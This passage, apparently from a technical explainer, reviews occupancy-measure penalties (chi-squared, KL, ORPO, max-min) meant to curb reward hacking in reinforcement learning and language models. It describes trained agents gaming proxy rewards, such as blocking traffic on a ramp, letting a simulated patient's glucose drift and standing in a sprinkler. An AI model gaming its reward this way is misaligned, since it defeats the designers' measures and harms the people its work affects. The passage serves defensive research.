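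Agents that use tools usually don't fit this pattern. If the state describes the files on a computer, many sequences of commands can lead to the same files, and other people or programs may change them unpredictably. A small change in how often an agent runs a risky command can then greatly change how much time it spends with files missing, as in the four-state example. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to diverge once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use.

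### Why chi-squared instead of KL?

As in the earlier vase example, chi-squared grows much faster than KL when the agent spends time in states the baseline rarely visits. For a state the agent visits a thousand times as often as the baseline, each visit counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. An agent can therefore visit very rare states and incur only a small KL penalty.

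Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how far this can go when the proxy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then raise its average proxy reward as much as it likes while its KL divergence stays as close to zero as it likes. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline earns an extreme reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the agent raises this to 1/t:

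| Extreme reward t | Gain in average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The proxy gain stays the same while KL shrinks towards zero and chi-squared grows without limit. If the extreme rewards are errors in the proxy, the agent earns a high score while the true reward stays about where it was under the baseline. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL has this weakness even when it penalises state occupancy instead of actions. With chi-squared, a small divergence always means a small proxy gain, because G̃ cannot exceed √χ². Both this bound and the definition of r require the proxy to have finite variance under the baseline.

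KL is safer if extreme rewards are very rare or impossible. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. The two open reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of these models overrated. A policy that produced their best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The case for chi-squared is therefore strongest where a few rare states can have enormous proxy rewards.

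### What the theorem says about side effects

The theorem concerns only the total true reward, so it covers a side effect only if the true reward counts it. Suppose that under the baseline, a robot's deliveries are on time half the time and a vase is broken 1% of the time, independently of the deliveries. The proxy is 1 when deliveries are on time and 0 otherwise. The true reward is the same, except that it subtracts 1 while the vase is broken, so r = 0.98.

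| What the agent does | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time, vase always whole | 1 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Always on time, vase always broken | 1 | 199 | −1.79 | −0.96 |

Although the proxy reward leaves out the vase and so cannot distinguish these two policies, the occupancy penalty can, as long as the state records whether the vase is broken.

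If a broken vase subtracts only 0.1, r rises to 0.9998, and the policy that keeps the vase broken has a guaranteed gain of 0.72. The guarantee is correct because punctual deliveries are worth more than the vase, but it applies to a policy that causes a side effect.

If the true reward ignores the vase, r is 1 and the recommended λ is zero, so nothing protects the vase. The same happens if the designer cares about the vase but estimates r from ratings by people who looked only at delivery times. The true reward includes things the designer never thought to mention, and the theorem covers them only if the value of r reflects them. Impact penalties are meant to prevent damage that nobody foresaw, but an estimate of r is most likely to be too high when there is such damage.

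A correct estimate can also go out of date. If the robot moves to a house where vases stand in the doorways, the baseline policy breaks more of them, and the proxy may track the true reward less well. The designer would have to measure the baseline's occupancy and r again before relying on the guarantee in the new house.

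## How is an occupancy penalty computed, and how well has it worked?

In a small gridworld, a program can estimate a policy's occupancy measure by running the policy many times and counting visits to each square. Counting fails when states vary continuously. A simulated patient's blood glucose, for example, hardly ever takes exactly the same value twice, so almost every state would have a count of zero or one, and the ratio μ/ν in the chi-squared divergence would be meaningless. An action-distribution penalty avoids this problem because a program can directly compare the probabilities the two policies assign to each action.

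Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the problem by training a neural network to estimate the ratio. They call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

### From a divergence to a reward

Standard training algorithms such as PPO expect a reward for each step, whereas the penalty √χ² depends on the whole distribution. Like Zahavy and colleagues' method, ORPO uses the slope of the objective as the reward for one round of training and then recalculates it, here at the agent's current occupancy. For the objective J(π,R̃) − λ√χ²(μ‖ν), the adjusted reward is

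R′(s,a) = R̃(s,a) − (λ/√χ²) · (μ(s,a)/ν(s,a) − 1).

The agent loses reward for steps it takes more often than the baseline does, and gains reward for those it takes less often. In the earlier vase example, the agent's share of "broken" is 0.5 and the baseline's is 0.1. The ratio of the agent's share to the baseline's is 5 for "broken" and 0.56 for "whole", and χ² is 1.78. With λ = 0.3, the agent loses 0.90 for each step with a broken vase and gains 0.10 for each step with a whole one.

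The network that estimates the ratio is a discriminator, which learns to guess which of the two policies a step came from. Each round of ORPO goes as follows:

1. Run the agent's current policy and the baseline policy, and collect the same number of runs from each.
2. Train the discriminator on these runs. Its output d(s,a) should be high for steps typical of the agent and low for steps typical of the baseline. The loss to minimise is the average of ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) over the agent's steps plus the average of ln(1 + eᵈ) over the baseline's.
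3. Estimate χ² by averaging eᵈ − 1 over the agent's steps.
4. Replace each proxy reward in the agent's runs with R′, using eᵈ in place of μ/ν.
5. Update the agent's policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards, and start again.

In the standard loss used in step 2, a single state-action pair contributes μ ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + ν ln(1 + eᵈ), whose slope with respect to d is (νeᵈ − μ)/(1 + eᵈ). The slope is zero when eᵈ = μ/ν, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs ln(μ/ν). Switching to a KL penalty changes only step 4, where the program subtracts λd from the proxy reward.

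The chi-squared version is unstable because it takes the exponential of the discriminator's output, so an output of 20 gives an estimated ratio of 485 million. Laidlaw and colleagues cap how much the penalty can change any one reward, and they drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

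However, the cap weakens the link to the theorem. In theory, a step the baseline never takes incurs an infinite penalty, but in the pandemic test described below, the penalty was capped at 0.1 per step. The proxy reward had a standard deviation of 0.08 under the baseline, so an agent could gain from such a step if it raised the proxy reward by more than about 1.25 standard deviations.

### The five tests

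Each test gives the agent a proxy reward that looks reasonable under the baseline policy but that a trained agent can exploit.

| Test | Baseline policy | Proxy reward | What an agent without a penalty does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: control some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Average speed, where the true reward counts commute time | Stops on the ramp and holds up everyone behind it |
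| Pandemic: set the level of lockdown | Imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones | Leaves out the political cost | Runs up political costs |
| Glucose: give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Imitates a conventional controller | Cost of treatment, where the true reward measures health risk | Lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range |
| Chatbot: answer a user's prompt | A language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on example answers | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters, where the "true" score comes from one with 8 billion | Writes nonsense |
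| Tomatoes: water plants in a gridworld | Trained on the true reward, then made to act at random 10% of the time | Gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered | Stands in the sprinkler |

Traffic and glucose are continuous-control problems. Unlike the side-effect experiments, all five tests score the agent on the true reward and keep no separate record of what it damaged. The political damage from a lockdown comes closest to a side effect, because the proxy reward leaves it out. If an agent harmed something that neither reward includes, its score would not drop.

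The tests also don't show how common reward hacking is. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that an agent without a penalty would reliably hack its reward, which gave the penalty something to prevent. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tests, the agent started training as a copy of the baseline policy.

### Results at the best weight

For each kind of penalty, they tried a range of weights and trained five agents with each. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty. Higher numbers are better.

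| Training | Traffic (×10³) | Pandemic | Glucose (×10³) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
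| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose experiment gives the strongest support for occupancy penalties. Neither action penalty improved on the baseline at any weight, while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true reward. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but it moves the patient's glucose steadily away from its usual range, as with the car on the cliff road.

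The results were less clear in traffic, where the chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, barely better than the baseline and much worse than the action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues write that occupancy penalties consistently beat action penalties, but this is true only if you count the better of the two occupancy versions in each test. Even then, the lead in traffic is small, at −1.15 against −1.29. The chi-squared penalty on states may have done poorly because the traffic rewards include acceleration, which the agent sets directly through its actions, and the theorem covers a penalty on states alone only if the rewards depend only on the state. But this can't fully explain the result, because the KL penalty on states scored −1.34.

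In the pandemic test, all the penalties prevented the collapse to −29.57 but did little more. The best result, −10.24, closed about a fifth of the gap to the agent trained on the true reward, and it came from KL rather than the chi-squared divergence that the theory recommends. In the tomato gridworld, the best penalised agents beat the agent trained on the true reward, so that agent's policy was not optimal and its score is not an upper limit.

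For the chatbot, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing occupancy, so the program needs no discriminator and the comparison is only between KL and chi-squared. The medians differ by only 0.13, but chi-squared was more reliable. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the baseline's. With chi-squared, it preferred the trained chatbot between 52% and 54% of the time, depending on the random seed. With KL, the median win rate was about the same, but one of the five chatbots had hacked its reward and won only 12% of comparisons.

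### Results at other weights

Laidlaw and colleagues found the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer with a hackable proxy doesn't have. It therefore matters how often a penalty helped at all. The counts below, taken from their reported results, show at how many of the seven weights tested the median agent with a chi-squared penalty beat the baseline.

| Penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
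|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| States | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| States and actions | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

By this measure too, the penalty on states and actions did better than the action penalty in three tests and equally well in the fourth. With a weight picked at random from the seven, it would have had a 61% chance of improving on the baseline (17 of 28), compared with 25% for the action penalty. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat the baseline at five of nine weights, and KL did so at two.

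When the weight was too low, the agent usually hacked its reward. In traffic, this began abruptly as the weight fell. With a penalty on states and actions, a weight of 0.00004 gave a median of −1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.06 across five seeds. Halving the weight gave a similar median but raised the standard deviation to 30, so at least one of the five agents must have hacked its reward. Halving it again gave a median of −54.

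The results are more puzzling at the highest weight, where λ equals the proxy reward's standard deviation under the baseline, σ_R̃. An agent's proxy gain in standard deviations cannot exceed √χ², so at this weight no policy can score higher than the baseline once the penalty is subtracted, and a perfectly trained agent would have no reason to move away from it. Yet the agents did move. The true reward rose from 5.86 to 7.99 in the tomato gridworld and fell from −72.6 to −113.3 in the glucose test, even though the glucose agent had started as a copy of the baseline.

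So either the penalty the agents faced differed somewhat from the formula, or PPO failed to optimise for it. The same doubt applies to both the good results at high weights and the bad ones, since an exact penalty would have prevented both.

### An under-trained discriminator

A year later, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng, identified one cause in the original ORPO program, which gave the discriminator only a few training updates per round. In the traffic test, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout.

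That number is telling. A discriminator that outputs 0 for every step has a loss of 2 ln 2 = 1.39, and an output of 0 means that it considers both policies equally likely to have taken the step. The estimated divergence is then zero. A loss of 1.39 would be correct if the two policies behaved identically. But when Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator for longer, its loss fell below 0.2 within each round, so it could evidently tell the policies apart. (A network trained for long enough can also memorise individual steps, which would lower the loss without improving the estimates.)

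In the vase example, the correct discriminator outputs are 1.61 for "broken" and −0.59 for "whole". With λ = 0.3, these outputs make a step with a broken vase worth 1.00 less than a step with a whole one. If an under-trained discriminator outputs only a tenth of these values, the difference shrinks to 0.29.

Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator only in the glucose test, where its outputs matched the exact log-ratio for states well. The two findings are compatible because the tests behaved differently. In the glucose and pandemic tests, Liu and colleagues found that longer training did little to lower the loss, and they stopped training early.

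They then repeated ORPO with a better-trained discriminator and measured the share of time each agent spent in state-action pairs that the baseline never visited. This share fell from 0.038% to 0.018% in traffic and from 0.025% to 0.003% in the tomato gridworld. These shares are small, but the theorem requires them to be zero, and a single step can do great harm if nothing limits how low the true reward can be there.

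Even so, it is hard to show that the baseline never visits a pair. In the gridworld, Liu and colleagues counted a pair as never visited if it did not appear in 1,000 runs of the baseline. Some of those pairs are probably only rare, because the baseline acts at random a tenth of the time and can in principle reach any square the agent can reach. The other tests have too many states to count, so there they treated a pair as unvisited if the discriminator's output grew without limit.

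This second method found no unvisited pairs in the pandemic test, but the published scores suggest that it missed some. The true reward in that test is the proxy reward minus the political cost. The baseline scored −12.01 on both, so it incurred no political cost. ORPO's agent scored −10.61 on the proxy and −12.84 on the true reward, so it must have incurred a political cost of 2.23. The agent therefore did something that the baseline never or almost never did, and the discriminator failed to detect it. Liu and colleagues suggest that their discriminator may be unable to recognise rare events.

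The pandemic test also exposes a gap in the theory. If political cost can only lower the reward, the proxy and true rewards agree in every state the baseline visits, so their correlation r is 1 and the recommended penalty weight is zero. Only the rule against leaving the baseline's support then protects the agent from political costs, and the cap and the discriminator's errors weaken that part of the penalty most.

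More data would reduce the error in the estimated ratio, but slowly. Liu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take sixteen times as much data. They also assume that the true ratio stays between two fixed positive limits, which excludes any state that only one of the policies visits. Even states that both policies visit can be missing from the data if they are rare. Each round of the pandemic test used 3,860 steps. If a baseline enters some state once in 10,000 steps, a sample of that size will miss it about two-thirds of the time (treating the steps as independent).

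Longer training is also expensive. It raised the total time for the glucose test from about 7 hours to 37, and for the traffic test from 5 to 10. The effect on true reward was mixed:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (×10³) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| ORPO, original training | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
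| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |

The traffic scores are not comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose baseline scored −2,280. A more accurate discriminator turned ORPO's failure in the pandemic test into a modest success and slightly improved its glucose score. It made the agent worse in the traffic and tomato tests, presumably because a stronger penalty also prevents useful departures from the baseline. The last row shows Liu and colleagues' own method, which trains the agent against the worst possible reward.

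### Worst-case returns

Liu and colleagues argue that the true reward in a benchmark is only one of many that the designer might have had in mind. They therefore also report each policy's worst-case return, meaning its return under the worst reward with the assumed correlation. They leave out pairs that the baseline never visited and set the scale so that the baseline scores 0.

| Policy | Traffic (r = 0.3) | Pandemic (r = 0.7) | Glucose (r = 0.9) | Chatbot (r = 0.4) | Tomatoes (r = 0.4) |
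|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO, original training | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −13,500 | −4,460,000 | −8.8 | – | −1.09 |
| Max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

Max-min training did far better than ORPO in the first three tests, as expected, because it is trained to maximise the worst-case return. Training the discriminator for longer also helped ORPO in every test where it applied, and this version of ORPO beat max-min in the tomato gridworld. But max-min visited fewer unseen pairs there, so it would do better if those pairs were bad enough.

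Every number in the table is negative. The theorems guarantee an improvement only if the worst-case return is above zero, so on these estimates they don't guarantee an improvement for any of the trained policies, including those that did raise the true reward. The evidence for the improvements in the earlier tables is therefore only experimental.

The negative scores for max-min are also odd. A perfect max-min agent could always score 0 by copying the baseline, and in traffic, pandemic and glucose the agent began as a copy. In traffic, training lowered its score from 0 to −268, although this was the measure it was meant to maximise. Either PPO was not maximising the objective or the estimates of χ² were badly inflated, and the published results do not show which.

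Results improve if the designer knows which features make up the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained another agent against the worst combination of the proxy's features (speed, acceleration and distance between cars, in the traffic test). Its worst-case return over all such combinations was positive (0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic test), while ORPO's was −0.69 and −2.41. The new agent also had the best true reward of any method in the pandemic test, at −9.90. When they recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, including the political cost, which was absent from training, the agent's worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee no longer held.

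They also drew 1,000 random combinations of features at each level of correlation and averaged the results. In both tests, the max-min agent had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. This check is more informative than the worst case alone, because the max-min agent was not trained to maximise an average.

### How repeatable are the results?

Liu and colleagues trained both methods at nine settings, from r = 0.1 to r = 0.9, converting each r into the theorem's recommended penalty weight for ORPO. The counts below, also from the full results, show how many of the nine settings gave a higher true reward than the baseline.

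| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Max-min | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Neither method was reliable across the whole range of settings. With max-min, the settings meant to be the most cautious were often among the worst. At r = 0.1 it scored −169.3 in the glucose test, against −79.7 for the baseline, although a setting that relies so little on the proxy should have kept it near the baseline. However, Liu and colleagues selected r using worst-case returns, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and their chosen settings beat the baseline in all four tests.

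ORPO's zero in the tomato gridworld contradicts the original results. In the rerun, ORPO's true reward was below 1 at every weight between 0.021 and 0.05, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05. Liu and colleagues themselves list 9.10 for ORPO with its recommended settings. The cause is unclear, but a difference this large in the simplest of the five environments suggests that the outcome depends heavily on training details other than the penalty weight.

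### Repairing the reward instead

An occupancy penalty leaves the faulty proxy reward unchanged and discourages the agent from visiting states where its faults might matter. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead use a baseline policy to correct the proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, is meant for settings where no good baseline exists, and it adds a learned correction g to the proxy reward. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward, a person compares some of its runs with runs of the baseline policy, and the program updates g to fit the person's choices.

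Fitting the choices alone would leave too many possibilities open. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a run in which a car blocks the ramp and 6 to a run of ordinary driving, and the person prefers the ordinary driving. The program could put this right by raising the second score or by lowering the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steer it towards lowering the first, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy was too generous to bad behaviour. They do this by adding two terms to the usual loss for learning from preferences:

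loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L⁺ penalises any correction to runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the run that the person preferred. Raising the score for ordinary driving by 5 would add 25 to L⁻, while lowering the score for blocking the ramp by 5 would add nothing. The weights on both penalties shrink each round, so the program can still learn the right reward if the proxy scores some behaviour too low.

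The method matched or beat every alternative tested on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks from the same source as the traffic, pandemic and glucose tests. It also needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A statistical model based on the true reward made the choices in these comparisons, whereas people might overlook a problem or disagree about it.

Repairing the reward suits a poor baseline much better than an occupancy penalty does. For example, an agent with a repaired reward would be free to abandon the HIV treatments in Li and colleagues' records. But the agent has to misbehave before anyone can correct it, so the early rounds need a simulator or a setting where mistakes do little harm. An occupancy penalty is meant to work from the start and to cover exploits that nobody has seen yet.

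A designer could combine an occupancy penalty with a better proxy reward, which correlates more closely with the true reward and so needs a lighter penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest using improved rewards in their method. A better proxy may not be enough by itself. In their chatbot test, training on the average score of five small reward models without an occupancy penalty raised the true score from 15.97 to only 16.12, while a single reward model with a chi-squared penalty reached 16.51.

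## How strong should the penalty be, and is there always a strength that works?

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the agent gains more reward from harmful behaviour than it loses to the penalty. If λ is too large, the agent copies the baseline policy and does not improve on it. Laidlaw and colleagues found both effects in their chatbot test. The table gives the median true reward with a chi-squared penalty, compared with 16.37 for the baseline policy.

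| Penalty weight λ | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 |

A penalty that was too light lowered the true reward much more than one that was too heavy. A weight about a third of the best one lowered it by 2.9, while a weight a hundred times the best one lowered it by only 0.5. A designer who has to guess the weight should therefore guess high, at least if the baseline is safe.

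Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight λ also has to convert units. If the reward counts tonnes of product and the penalty counts kilograms of waste, λ sets how much product a kilogram of waste is worth. A weight that works in one environment therefore can't be used to infer the right weight for another.

### Trial and error

In the early gridworlds and in the tests of ORPO, researchers picked the penalty weight with the best hidden score. A designer who picked by the proxy reward instead would choose an agent that hacks that reward.

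Without a hidden score, a designer can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail even if a good weight exists. Suppose a careful plan earns 10 and deviates from the baseline by 1, a careless plan earns 18 and deviates by 2, and doing nothing earns 0. The careful plan is best for any weight λ between 8 and 10. A designer who starts at 12 and goes down in steps of 5 gets an agent that does nothing at 12 and a careless one at 7. Smaller steps would find the right range, but each step means training and watching another agent. The designer also learns that a weight is too low only when the agent causes harm.

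Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty strength at which a penalised agent behaves just like one that must keep its total deviation under a fixed limit. Some designers may find it easier to specify that limit than to specify λ.

### Calculating the weight from the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem recommends λ = σ_R̃ √(1−r²) for the √χ² penalty. The designer can measure σ_R̃, the proxy reward's standard deviation under the baseline, but usually doesn't know the correlation r. How much this matters depends on how good the proxy is:

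| Correlation r | Recommended λ, as a multiple of σ_R̃ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.9998 | 0.02 |

A rough estimate of the correlation is enough when the proxy is poor, but small errors matter more when it is good. Mistaking a correlation of 0.3 for 0.5 lowers the weight by only 9%, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.98 cuts it by more than half.

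The weights that worked best in practice were near the bottom of this table. For the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, the best weight was a fifth of σ_R̃ in the traffic, glucose and tomato tests, and a fiftieth in the pandemic test. The formula gives these weights only when r is about 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. Either these proxies correlated extremely well with the true rewards under the baseline, or the formula gives larger weights than the tests needed. The formula's weights are probably somewhat larger than necessary, because the theorem has to hold for every true reward with the given correlation.

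### Choosing by the worst case

Liu and colleagues used the worst-case return to choose r for their max-min agents. This choice matters more for their agents than for ORPO. The weight on their penalty relative to the proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, is √(1−r²)/r, which falls from about 10 at r = 0.1 to about 0.5 at r = 0.9.

One difficulty is that Liu and colleagues evaluated each agent against rewards with the correlation, r, that it had trained for. A higher r rules out more of the rewards under which a policy would do badly, so the same policy looks better. One traffic policy had a worst-case return of −2,795 at r = 0.1, −268 at r = 0.3 and −22 at r = 0.9. They acknowledge that it is unclear which of these figures is meaningful when r is unknown.

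The worst-case return can also be a poor guide to the true reward. In the tomato gridworld, the agents trained at r = 0.1 and r = 0.4 had almost the same worst-case return (−1.34 and −1.37), but their true rewards were 0.13 and 8.24, compared with 5.96 for the baseline. The agent trained at r = 0.2 had the highest worst-case return, −0.72. Liu and colleagues nevertheless used r = 0.4, and the agent trained at that setting spent about 1/200 as much time in state-action pairs that the baseline never visited.

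They suggest that designers who know nothing about r start with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4. There is reason to doubt this advice, because in their own results the max-min agent did much worse than the baseline at both values, in the pandemic test (about −19 against −12) and in the glucose test (below −113 against −80, in thousands). They also suggest choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. For each r, the regret is the gap between the policy's worst-case return and the best that any policy could achieve at that r.

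### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with one that changes after every decision. Once the agent has acted, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures the harm done. The designer sets a target α for the average loss, and the program updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, which makes a rate of one in twenty.

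Adding up the updates shows why the method works. After n decisions, the average loss is exactly α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn), so it can stay above the target only if λ keeps growing. But above some weight λ̄ the agent always takes the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume to be harmless, and λ then falls. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ + η, provided it starts below that level, and

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

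If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the limit is 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000. This limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose.

The method needs a harmless fallback action in every state, and someone has to notice the harm. Noticing it is hard in cases of reward hacking, where the usual measure of success looks fine. Overman and Bayati add that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It controls an average over many decisions, and λ rises only after the harm has happened.

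### When no weight works

All these methods assume that a suitable weight exists. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski tested this assumption for occupancy penalties in four gridworlds:

- **Box Moving:** The agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty square at the bottom pays a bonus of 5.
- **Absent Supervisor:** The shortest route crosses a square that the agent should avoid, but crossing it reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time.
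- **Tomato Watering:** A bucket makes every plant look watered.
- **Rocks and Diamonds:** The agent should deliver diamonds and avoid delivering rocks. Each delivered diamond pays 1 per step, but a switch makes each rock pay 10.

For each of 10 random seeds, the experiment compared three policies. The frozen policy, which served as the baseline, learned in a safe version of the world, without the flaw, and then stopped learning. The hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and the desired policy, called the Oracle, trained on the true reward. The experiment estimated the policies' returns and occupancies from 1,000 runs, then tested whether any positive λ would rank the desired policy above the other two.

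Let J_F, J_O and J_H be the proxy returns of the frozen, desired and hacking policies, and let D_O and D_H be the divergences of the last two from the frozen policy. The frozen policy's own divergence is zero. The desired policy beats the frozen one if J_O − λD_O > J_F, which means

λ < (J_O − J_F)/D_O.

It beats the hacking policy if J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H, or λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O. When the hacking policy is further from the baseline than the desired policy, D_H − D_O is positive and this becomes

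λ > (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O).

When the hacking policy is at least as close to the baseline as the desired policy is, the second condition can hold only if the desired policy earns more proxy reward. No weight works for Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant because the poisonous reaction is as productive as the harmless one and closer to the baseline.

Suppose the frozen policy earns 5, the desired policy earns 7 at a divergence of 1, and the hacking policy earns 15. The penalised scores depend on how far the hacking policy is from the baseline:

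| λ | Frozen | Desired | Hacking, divergence 8 | Hacking, divergence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 5 | 4.6 | −4.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | −9 | 3 |

With a divergence of 8, the agent chooses the desired policy for any λ between 8/7 (about 1.14) and 2. With a divergence of 4, no λ works, because it would have to be both below 2 and above 8/3 (about 2.67). As the designer lowers λ, the agent switches directly from the frozen policy to the hacking one at λ = 2.5, however small the steps. Under Overman and Bayati's update rule, λ would stay around 2.5 and the agent would hack just often enough to meet the target, without ever choosing the desired policy.

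If the hacking policy earns the most proxy reward of the three, the two conditions combine into one:

(J_O − J_F)/D_O > (J_H − J_F)/D_H.

For any penalty strength to work, the desired policy must gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. In the example, the desired policy gains 2 per unit, while the hacking policy gains 1.25 if its divergence is 8 and 2.5 if its divergence is 4. A strict limit on √χ² has the same problem. If the hacking policy's divergence is 4, an agent limited to a divergence of 1 could follow that policy in a quarter of its runs and the frozen policy in the rest. It would earn 7.5, more than the desired policy's 7.

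This ratio links the study to Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, although neither paper makes the connection. Under the theorem, any policy that gains more than σ_R̃ √(1−r²) of proxy reward per unit of √χ² must raise the true reward. A policy that stays within the baseline's support but lowers the true reward must therefore gain less than that. If the desired policy gains more, the recommended weight lies between the two policies' ratios and ranks all three policies correctly. So if no weight ranks them correctly, the theorem could not have guaranteed that the desired policy improves the true reward.

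### How often a weight existed

Opryshko and colleagues built each policy in two ways from the learned values of actions. The softmax version chooses every action with some probability, and more valuable actions more often. The near-greedy version takes the best action except for a 5% chance of acting at random. The table gives the share of seeds for which some weight worked:

| Policies | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
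|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The softmax results are harder to interpret. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.9, a standard softmax policy picks the better one only 52% of the time, so even the "desired" policy may behave quite badly. The near-greedy policies are closer to what a designer would use, and for them a working penalty weight existed in at most 60% of seeds. In Rocks and Diamonds, the penalty fails because a rock gives ten times as much reward as a diamond, so the hacking policy has to be many times further from the baseline than the desired policy before any weight can separate the two.

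These results are consistent with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalties beat the baseline in every test at the best weight, because the two papers set different standards. Opryshko and colleagues asked whether the penalty could favour the best policy for the true reward, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues asked only whether ORPO improved on the baseline. If the example where no weight works had a fourth policy that earned 5.9 at a divergence of 0.3, that policy would gain 3 per unit of divergence, so a weight of 2.7 would rank it first. The agent would then make a small, safe improvement instead of a large one.

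The baselines differed too. Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato baseline behaved correctly except when it acted at random, a tenth of the time, so a policy close to it could do much better. The frozen policies came from a different version of each world and needed more correction.

Opryshko and colleagues also scored ready-made policies rather than training agents with an occupancy penalty. Training might find a policy that scores higher than all three, so a weight that ranks these three correctly might still produce a different policy. They did not test occupancy penalties on their continuous-control tasks, the kind of problem where ORPO had its clearest success. Their study shows that some simple worlds have no suitable weight, but four gridworlds are too few to show how common this is.

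### Screening what the agent learns from

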